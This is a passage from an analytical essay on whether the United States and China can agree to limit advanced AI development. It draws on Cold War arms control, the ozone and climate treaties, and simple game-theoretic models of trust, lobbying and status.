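Chinese and Western experts could hardly have written these texts together if they had incompatible ideas of what makes AI dangerous. But the people who attend such meetings are unusually worried about AI and unusually experienced in working with foreigners. Andrew Yao, one of the most prominent Chinese participants, spent decades at American universities. The scientists also had little to lose by signing, because agreeing on a research priority doesn't oblige anybody to stop building a model or admit an inspector.

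Some disagreements about values would remain after any amount of discussion. Since 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The US government could not impose a political test of that kind without violating the First Amendment, and many Americans would call it censorship. A common standard for "harmful content" would therefore probably fail. Under Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues' approach, each country would set its own rules on political speech, and the two governments would agree on tests of whether AI systems help users make biological weapons, which both want to prevent.

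Clearing up a misunderstanding doesn't always increase trust. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that China views American technology controls as an attempt to contain its AI development and preserve American hegemony. Many American supporters of the controls do want to keep China behind, so a more accurate translation of their speeches would not reassure Beijing. Xiao acknowledges that the major powers have different values, but puts more weight on the security dilemma and recommends starting with technical discussions, such as ranking the risks of military AI.

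The two governments' dispute over the United Nations' role in governing AI is not a misunderstanding either. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Opinion on the danger of losing control of AI differs within countries as well as between them. The Chinese and American scientists who signed the Beijing red lines agree with each other more than some of them agree with their own governments. President Trump called fears of extinction from AI a conspiracy, but many of the best-known AI researchers in North America share those fears.

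## Historical cases in which these obstacles were or were not overcome

Distrust, exaggerated threats and reluctant companies also hindered earlier agreements on dangerous technologies. Of the five cases below, two ended in agreements that achieved most of their aims, one in a treaty that a signatory secretly broke, and two in arms races.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was trying to build one. Both countries would have benefited from avoiding an arms race that might destroy their cities. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the rival plans for international control that the two governments proposed within days of each other that June.

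Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan to the United Nations' new atomic energy commission. Under the plan, an international authority would manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union would accept a survey of its resources at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until later. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, with countries destroying all atomic weapons within three months. They would keep the veto and punish violators under their own laws.

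Each plan required the other side to take the first big risk. The United States could have learned about Soviet uranium under Baruch's plan and then abandoned the plan. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, said it was like asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to give up their bombs without knowing whether Stalin was building his own. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

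An earlier American draft, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, had tried to reduce this risk. It proposed that the international authority own reactors and other plants and spread them across several countries, so that no major power would be left without facilities on its territory if the agreement collapsed. This would have eased the commitment problem, though the Americans would still have been the only ones who knew how to build a bomb.

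American officials also misjudged how long their monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States did. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

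Better forecasts probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure "overdetermined", meaning it had several strong causes. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspections, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones, but Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

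### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many American politicians came to believe the Soviets were gaining a dangerous lead in missiles. Both countries would have gained from avoiding an expensive build-up, but American officials couldn't tell how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, compares the American estimate from February 1960 with the number of Soviet launchers that analysts later established.

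| Date | Actual launchers | Main American estimate | US Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Analysts knew that the Soviet Union was testing a powerful missile and assumed it would build many of them. But the missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better one. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) explains that because analysts couldn't monitor most of the country, they did not treat the lack of evidence of deployment as a sign that the missiles had not been deployed.

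That was reasonable up to a point, but the lack of evidence should have made a large programme seem less likely. Suppose analysts had thought a large programme and a small one equally likely, and had expected a 50 percent chance of finding no launch sites under a large programme and a 95 percent chance under a small one. Finding none should then have lowered the probability of a large programme from 50 to about 34 percent. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a large force would need up to 500,000 construction workers, yet nobody had seen signs of work on that scale.

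The forecasts also matched the interests of the agencies that made them. In August 1960 the Air Force, which ran America's bombers and long-range missiles, expected the Soviet Union to have 700 launchers by mid-1963. The CIA director expected 400, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, expected 200. The Army thought its colleagues were wrong to dismiss the negative evidence, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*.

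Politicians also had reasons to prefer the higher figures. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that Democratic candidates, including John F. Kennedy, benefited from using Air Force estimates in the 1960 election. Kennedy received an intelligence briefing during the campaign, but Day's *Of myths and missiles* points out that satellites had not yet settled whether a missile gap existed.

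The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, deliberately encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power.

The dispute over missile numbers also damaged diplomacy. On 1 May 1960 the CIA sent a U-2 spy plane to look for launch sites, and the Soviet Union shot it down. A summit in Paris collapsed about two weeks later.

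Satellite photographs and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, corrected the estimates. In September 1961 American intelligence put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, although the Air Force still thought there had been about 50 that summer, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Accurate numbers did not stop the arms race. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built a huge force of its own. But satellites did let the two governments check the limits on missile launchers that they agreed to in 1972.

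### From the 1983 war scare to the INF Treaty

In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes the larger manoeuvres around it, which included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons to the units that would fire them and grounded most of their aircraft, probably to have them ready for combat. General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, chose not to raise the alert level in response, which may have prevented an escalation.

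American officials disagreed about whether Soviet leaders were really afraid. An intelligence estimate in May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not think a conflict was imminent. In 1990 a presidential advisory board with access to all the American files concluded that the fear had been genuine. It criticised analysts for assuming that because Americans knew they would not start a world war, Soviet leaders must know it too. This was the mirror-imaging error described earlier. Jones and colleagues consider the board's report the strongest evidence that the danger was real, but historians still disagree about it.

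President Reagan had already begun to change his mind. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to reassure them. In June 1984 he wrote that there was still good reason to believe the Soviets meant America harm, but that "maybe they are scared of us", and he wanted to meet their leader to find out (both quoted in National Security Archive, 2013).

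Little came of this until Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. He and Reagan met repeatedly, and in December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, and allowed each other's inspectors to check. Reagan had proposed eliminating the most important of these missiles in 1981, but Soviet leaders thought the offer was one-sided.

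Reagan's diary is good evidence that he revised his view of Soviet fears, but not that this led to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Some historians give more credit to NATO's deployment of new missiles from late 1983, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. Others emphasise the weak Soviet economy or Gorbachev's own beliefs. The change of Soviet leader was probably necessary, because Reagan's new attitude achieved little before Gorbachev took power. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

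### The Montreal and Kyoto protocols

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Every country had an interest in preventing this, but the companies that made CFCs profited from selling them.

The American company DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs. In the 1970s it promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful, but it questioned the evidence and opposed further restrictions. It also researched substitutes, then largely stopped around 1980. The substitutes would have cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would have bought them unless governments restricted CFCs.

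In 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits on CFCs. Scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica the year before, and new American regulations seemed likely. If the United States had acted alone, DuPont's European competitors could have kept selling CFCs elsewhere. An international agreement would bind those competitors too and create a market for substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to supply. CFCs also made up only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales.

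The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman rejected a request from three senators to stop producing CFCs altogether. Less than three weeks later, after a major scientific review found that the ozone layer was already thinning, the company announced that it would phase them out.

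James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 article that DuPont's strategy was largely commercial. The timing of the final decision suggests that science mattered too, since the company's commercial position had hardly changed in those three weeks. Either way, DuPont could obey the treaty and stay in business.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited developed countries' greenhouse-gas emissions, was much less successful. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that seriously harmed the American economy or set no limits for developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Fossil-fuel companies lobbied against it, and most had no product that could replace their main business.

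The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols in a 2007 article, using estimates of their costs and benefits to the United States. The Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits worth $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would have been $1,363 billion even if no other country had complied. The Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it benefits worth only $12 billion.

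By these figures, the United States would have benefited from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so it didn't need to trust them to comply, while the Kyoto Protocol would have left it worse off even if every country complied. Economists have since raised their estimates of the damage from climate change, and many other governments did accept Kyoto's costs. But the comparison suggests that the Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because it required much less trust and sacrifice.

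The Montreal Protocol encouraged countries to join by restricting members' trade in CFCs with non-members and, from 1990, by providing a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. Scientists could check for large violations by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

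The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the Soviet Union had promised anything in return. American officials thought biological weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons. Both governments then signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned developing or possessing biological weapons. The treaty had no inspections, because germs are easy to hide and laboratories also need them for vaccines and medicine.

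The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and included work on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The American officials who suspected a weapons accident were right. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that Russia had inherited it.

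This suspicion was justified, but a state can be right about a rival's general conduct and still make false accusations. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Most scientists who have studied the samples now think they were bee droppings.

Soviet officials also suspected the Americans of cheating. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed this until he visited former American weapons sites in 1991. The belief may have been convenient for someone in his job, but if many of his colleagues shared it, inspections could have removed one reason for the Soviet programme as well as exposing it.

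The United States needed little trust in the Soviet Union to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. It had already given up its own biological weapons and could threaten nuclear retaliation, so it expected to lose little if the Soviet Union cheated. Countries later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheats and feared they would expose commercial secrets.

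### How AI compares

The last row of the table describes a possible agreement between the United States and China to limit the training of the most powerful AI models.

| Case | Main obstacle | Ability to verify | Main actors | Corporate stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Distrust and incompatible terms | Low without inspections that Stalin opposed | Two governments | Small |
| Missile gap | Exaggerated threat | Low until satellites | Two governments | Arms makers gained from a build-up |
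| INF Treaty | Mutual fear | High, with inspectors and satellites | Two governments | Small |
| Montreal Protocol | Producers' resistance | Fairly high | A few producers at first, later every country | Moderate, with profitable substitutes |
| Kyoto Protocol | Cost, and no limits for developing countries | Fairly high for most emissions | Dozens of governments | Very large |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Secret cheating | Very low | Dozens of governments at first | Small |
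| Limit on AI training | All of these to some extent | Uncertain, better for very large data centres | Two governments and the leading companies | Very large |

*The Tragedy of Productivity* compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and rates it as harder to control on most of them. For example, biological weapons are widely considered shameful, while leading in AI brings prestige. Armies could usually replace chemical and biological weapons with conventional ones, but AI has no close substitute. These ratings are one author's judgement.

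AI most resembles the Baruch case in the order of concessions. The United States is ahead and would have to give up some of its lead, while China would have to reveal information that might help an attacker. Zaidi and Dafoe list several differences, some of which make coordination on AI harder and others easier. Governments controlled nuclear technology in the 1940s, whereas companies are developing AI, and its dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city. More nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating, but there is no obvious point at which more powerful AI stops being useful. On the other hand, today's great powers know more about each other and have less sharply opposed interests.

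Some of the people who warn of an AI race with China profit from the response, as did some of those who warned of a missile gap with the Soviet Union. But analysts can learn far more about Chinese AI than they could about Soviet missiles, because Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to test. A secret military project would be harder to assess.

American and Chinese leaders could follow Reagan's example and consider whether their rival is afraid. The treaty he signed would be harder to copy. Inspectors could count missiles and watch workers destroy them, and no company needed those missiles to serve its customers. The chips that train a dangerous model also have civilian uses, such as running a hospital's software.

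AI resembles CFCs in that a few companies dominate the most advanced work. A binding limit on AI might also reward whichever company was best at making models safe, much as the limits on CFCs rewarded companies that made substitutes. But CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while advanced models are almost all of Anthropic's. AI would look more like fossil fuels than CFCs if safer models couldn't do much of what customers pay for.

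Like biological research, AI has so many civilian uses that a government could hide forbidden work among them. The largest training runs need huge data centres, so they should be easier to detect than a biological weapons laboratory. However, the United States could tolerate some risk of Soviet cheating because it thought biological weapons had little military value, and few American officials would say that about superintelligence.

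Less ambitious agreements have better precedents. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes a similar agreement under which governments would share information about how they deploy autonomous military systems, without having to give up any weapons.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

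These cases are famous because of how they ended. Anyone who studies only successes can easily mistake a common circumstance for a cause. Suppose leaders changed their view of a rival in eight out of ten successful negotiations. That would suggest the change helped if it had happened in only two out of ten failed negotiations, but not if it had happened in eight of those too.

Historical failures can also mislead. The missile gap is a popular example of exaggerating a rival's strength, but the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that American intelligence later underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy, and did so for much longer than it had overestimated them. Someone who knew only about the missile gap might discount even correct warnings about a rival.

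The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of nuclear weapons in 1946, but agreed to ban one type of nuclear missile in 1987. They distrusted each other in both periods, so distrust alone can't explain the different outcomes. Stalin refused inspections and Gorbachev accepted them, which seems a more promising explanation. But by 1987 both countries also had thousands of other nuclear weapons, so either could survive being cheated on the missile ban. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to protect it if the United States cheated.

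Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch negotiations are effectively a single observation, since one large shock could have changed the result. They recommend studying how officials formed their beliefs and responded to information, not just whether they reached an agreement. Reagan's diary and the CIA's missile estimates are valuable for this kind of study because they were written before anyone knew how events would turn out.

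A larger study would also have to include the many arms races in which nobody seriously attempted an agreement. In a 2020 article on why arms control is so rare, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman blame the trade-off described earlier, in which thorough inspections can expose a country's defences. If they are right, the most useful preparation for an AI agreement may be to develop ways of checking what a data centre is doing without exposing everything else inside it.

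## Combined effects and the case that non-cooperation is rational

Several obstacles may together prevent an agreement on AI even if none would do so alone. A government might be able to overcome either its officials' suspicion or its public's pride, but not both at once. Many scholars doubt that such obstacles matter much, because they think the United States and China have good reasons to refuse limits on AI.

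### How small obstacles add up

Two additions to the illustrative assurance game show how obstacles combine. Let *b* be the private gain from racing that lobbying adds to a government's payoff, such as campaign money or the support of a grateful industry. The government gets this gain by racing, whatever its rival does. Let *s* be the status cost of being the side that held back alone. As before, *p* is the probability that the rival will restrain itself. Restraint pays when

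4*p* − *s*(1 − *p*) ≥ 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) + *b*,

which simplifies to

*p* ≥ (2 + *b* + *s*) / (3 + *s*).

If *b* and *s* are both zero, the trust threshold is two-thirds, as before. Nobody has measured *b* or *s* for any government, so the numbers in the table are only illustrations. They are for a case in which the evidence supports 80 percent confidence in the rival.

| Obstacle | Officials' confidence | Confidence needed | Best choice |
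|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | Restraint |
| Bias that lowers confidence by 10 points | 70% | 67% | Restraint |
| Status cost (*s* = 1) | 80% | 75% | Restraint |
| The same bias and status cost together | 70% | 75% | Racing |
| Gain from lobbying (*b* = 0.5) | 80% | 83% | Racing |

The bias and the loss of status are together enough to start a race, but neither is enough alone. Removing either would have prevented the race, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused it. A negotiator could work on whichever was easier to change, perhaps by getting both countries to agree in advance that either could resume development without embarrassment if the other cheated.

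In the lobbying example, officials read the evidence correctly and still race. Better intelligence would help only if it justified more than 83 percent confidence that the rival would hold back. Once *b* reaches 1, the threshold is 100 percent whatever the status cost, and a larger *b* turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Fear of being the only one to hold back can't create a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that was certain its rival would hold back would have nothing to fear. Pride can create one only if coming second hurts even when both countries hold back, as in the earlier example of a limit that froze the ranking.

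An obstacle within one government can also give another government a good reason to race. Suppose American officials have no bias and no concern for status, but don't know how much their Chinese counterparts trust them. They think any level of Chinese confidence between 60 and 100 percent is equally likely. If China needs 67 percent confidence to hold back, there is an 83 percent chance that it will, so the United States should hold back too. If a status cost of 1 raises China's threshold to 75 percent, that chance falls to about 63 percent, and the United States should race. Someone who studied only the American government would correctly conclude that its distrust was rational, but would miss that China's concern for status had caused it.

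### Why refusal may be reasonable

The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue in *How States Think* (2023) that most states are rational most of the time. They define a rational strategy as one that rests on "a credible theory or some combination of credible theories" and results from a deliberative process (quoted in Doğan's review). Policymakers seldom have enough information to calculate the odds, so they rely on theories of how international politics works. These theories need not be true, as another review of the book (2024) explains.

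As Lawfare's review emphasises, Mearsheimer and Rosato judge whether a decision was rational by how leaders made it rather than by how it turned out. This guards against hindsight. They consider Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine rational, although McDermott uses Putin's hope of a three-day victory to illustrate the planning fallacy. They count the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 among the exceptions that were not rational.

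A decision to race for advanced AI could easily pass their test. Mearsheimer's own theory, offensive realism, holds that great powers should gain as much power as they can. Officials who debated this theory and then chose to race would count as rational. So would officials who chose restraint after debating defensive realism, which holds that states mainly want security and often provoke their rivals by seeking more power. A refusal to cooperate can therefore count as rational under the test even if it was unwise.

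Mearsheimer and Rosato's test also does not require officials to estimate a rival's intentions accurately. Advisers who share a bias could deliberate at length and still be too suspicious, much as the groups in Kertzer and colleagues' experiment kept their members' biases. Mearsheimer and Rosato might call the advisers' decision rational, but it would be a mistake by a standard that requires beliefs to be as accurate as the evidence allows.

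Mearsheimer and Rosato would object to the trust threshold too. Law & Liberty's *Adding Aristotle to Foreign Policy* notes that their book challenges both political psychology and expected-utility maximisation, which means choosing the option with the best average payoff, weighting each outcome by its probability. The threshold is a calculation of that kind. If China's trustworthiness can't be quantified, nobody can show that a bias lowered the estimate by 10 points. This is a good reason not to take the exact figures seriously, but officials still have to decide whether they trust a rival enough, and they can pay more or less attention to the evidence when they do.

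One AI-specific reason to refuse limits is that promises about software are hard to verify. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe explain why nuclear inspections are a poor model. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about the country's conventional forces, but inspectors of an AI model might need to see its algorithms, training data and the government's plans for using it. Watching large data centres would be less intrusive but may not work for long. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If cheating is that easy to hide, the evidence may never support 80 percent confidence in a rival.

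Another reason not to cooperate is that a lead may be decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A country that cheated on an agreement undetected for that year would end up about nine years ahead.

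Fear of being dominated enters the formula in the same place as fear of humiliation, because both make it worse to be the only country that held back. If the harm from domination is 10, the threshold rises to 12/13, or about 92 percent. A government that refused an agreement at 80 percent confidence would then be acting sensibly, but outside observers could not distinguish it from an extremely proud government.

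Such a fear might still come partly from lobbying. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, whether or not they are right. He advises a leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, but notes that companies have strong incentives to oversell it to attract investment. An official could therefore reason carefully from a company's exaggerated estimate.

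The two governments may also want incompatible things. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. It also says China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Washington might see no value in a treaty without that access, and greater empathy between the governments would not resolve that conflict.

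The US and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, so Chatham House overstated the problem when it said that the rivalry had brought global discussions of AI governance to a standstill. But the channel doesn't require either country to open its models to inspectors, so the main obstacle remains. Chatham House suspects that lasting rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing would be worse for politicians than coordinating.

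Some of the barriers on Chatham House's list support the institutional explanation instead. Companies resist transparency rules for commercial reasons, and regulators lack the staff, computing power and legal authority to examine the companies' models. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. Such barriers can outlast any individual official without serving the country's interests.

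### Do both countries want restraint?

A government's decision not to coordinate is a failure only if it would gain by coordinating. Experts disagree about whether governments would gain from coordinated limits on advanced AI, mostly because they expect different things from the technology.

Katzke and Futerman think both countries would gain enormously. In their example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each country and joint racing is worth 1. Two cells of their printed table seem to have been swapped, but their text implies that a country gets 2 by racing alone and 0 by holding back alone. Restraint then pays when

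10*p* ≥ 2*p* + (1 − *p*),

or *p* ≥ 1/9. A government would need only 11 percent confidence in its rival.

The other obstacles matter much less when the stakes are this high. Adding a lobbying gain of 0.5 and a status loss of 1 to Katzke and Futerman's payoffs raises the threshold from 11 to 25 percent, compared with a rise from 67 to 88 percent in the original assurance game. If Katzke and Futerman are right about the stakes, a government that refuses to cooperate either doesn't believe the stakes are that high or is probably making a very large mistake.

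Katzke and Futerman also argue that the United States could beat China to superintelligence and lose its own democracy as a result. Whoever controlled the superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have so much power within the country that a coup would become far easier. But Katzke and Futerman grant only for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, so their case is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts this.

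Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China and the United States have a "vital interest" in averting a race to superintelligence. They doubt that either country is fully committed to racing, and cite the American decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. A government determined to win would be unlikely to supply its rival. But the sales might also show that Nvidia's lobbying or Trump's trade diplomacy prevailed over a strategy of racing.

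Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the danger is shared but don't think promises can reduce it. They expect humans to lose control if developers let AI research run itself at full speed. Yet they call a treaty without verification "toothless" and say a voluntary pause would fail because armies want the capabilities that would trigger the pause. Two of them, Schmidt and Wang, had earlier helped to spread the idea of a race with China.

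Hendrycks and colleagues recommend deterrence instead, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin in secret, by coercing insiders to tamper with the training data or by hacking the training process, then move on to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, since data centres above ground are easy to hit.

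Deterrence could work even where trust can't, because it makes racing less attractive. Suppose racing against a restrained rival is worth 5, so that the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival had an even chance of wrecking the project and leaving the racer with 1, the expected value of racing would fall to 3. With the other payoffs unchanged, the countries would be back in the original assurance game, with its threshold of two-thirds.

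In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that this arrangement would be stable. If companies learned to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain. They also don't see how sabotage would stop progress that comes from better algorithms and chips. Two nuclear powers would have to judge which of the other's data centres were dangerous, and they could misread ordinary ones. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more transparency about data centres and clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, so even their alternative to trust needs some cooperation.

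Other experts expect AI to be an important but ordinary technology. Amadori and colleagues call this the replacement doctrine: AI will take over many human tasks without letting one country dominate the rest or causing human extinction. On this view, a limit on advanced AI would mainly reduce growth. If joint racing is worth 5 to each country and joint restraint only 4, neither government gives up a possible gain by refusing to stop.

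Slowing down could even be harmful. Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which no government knows what its rivals can do, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed itself is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and security, and warns that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, and governments that fear losing have good reason to hide what they are doing.

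People who reject limits on superintelligence may still support a narrower agreement. Fearon worries more about terrorists using AGI to make biological weapons than about one country conquering another, and thinks the United States and China could both want to prevent that. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", in which leading countries and companies would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts.

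Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, which would make a pause more attractive to governments. They cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the paper's authors work for the institute, which campaigns for such a ban, although Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the finding. Neither poll measures what American or Chinese leaders believe.

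### How to tell the explanations apart

A refusal to cooperate looks much the same whatever its cause, but the possible explanations predict different outcomes if just one circumstance were to change.

| Change | If bias is the obstacle | If company influence is the obstacle | If distrust is reasonable | If interests conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification improves | Officials discount the new evidence | Companies that would lose money still resist | Governments become more willing | Little changes unless cheating brings a penalty |
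| Nobody knows who made the proposal | Support rises | Little changes | Little changes once officials can check the terms | Little changes |
| A company's revenue shifts | Little changes | Lobbying shifts, and policy follows | Little changes | Little changes |
| A new leader takes office | Policy may change quickly | Little changes if the same companies keep their access | Little changes | Little changes |

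No one has observed the effect of better verification on an AI agreement, since neither country has accepted inspections. The closest evidence comes from the Cold War. Satellites corrected American estimates of Soviet missiles in 1961, but the United States and the Soviet Union didn't agree to limit their launchers until 1972. Verification therefore seems to have made an agreement possible without being enough to produce one. A method that revealed only what a data centre was doing would provide a stronger test, because a government that still refused inspections could no longer cite the risk of exposing its secrets.

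Researchers have tested whether people judge a proposal by who wrote it, but not with proposals about AI. Americans judging nuclear cuts and Israelis judging peace plans rated a proposal lower when it was attributed to an adversary. In Kertzer and colleagues' experiment, individual Americans did not do this with a Chinese trade proposal. Researchers could easily show officials a draft rule on reporting AI incidents and vary the country that supposedly wrote it. Experts could explain the terms to everyone first, so that officials had less reason to treat the author's identity as a clue to hidden loopholes. Any remaining gap in ratings would be better evidence of bias than the 46-point gap between attributing the nuclear cuts to Reagan and attributing them to Gorbachev.

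The evidence on revenue is hard to interpret. DuPont supported international limits on CFCs when it stood to gain from selling substitutes, as the corporate explanation predicts. The American government loosened its chip rules in January 2026, which suited Nvidia, but tightened them in November against the company's interests. Relations with Beijing and the scandal around Nvidia were also changing, so neither decision shows how much the company's revenue mattered. A better test would be whether several companies' advice to Washington changed when their Chinese sales rose or fell for reasons unrelated to policy.

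The United States has changed presidents twice since 2020, which tests part of the prediction about leaders. Siddiqui and colleagues found considerable continuity. Controls on semiconductor exports began under Trump in 2020, Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times, and Trump's second administration at first signalled that it would simplify them, not abolish them. Both presidents also kept talking to Beijing. Conflicting interests or reasonable distrust could explain this continuity, but it could also occur if the same companies kept their influence or if officials in both parties shared the same suspicion of China. Policy did change in some respects. Trump's officials avoided the word "safety" and later allowed the H200 sales.

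The Soviet Union's change of leader in 1985 had a much larger effect, because Gorbachev soon accepted the kind of inspections his predecessors had resisted. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, so nobody knows whether another Chinese leader facing the same American lead in AI and the same chip controls would make the same choices.
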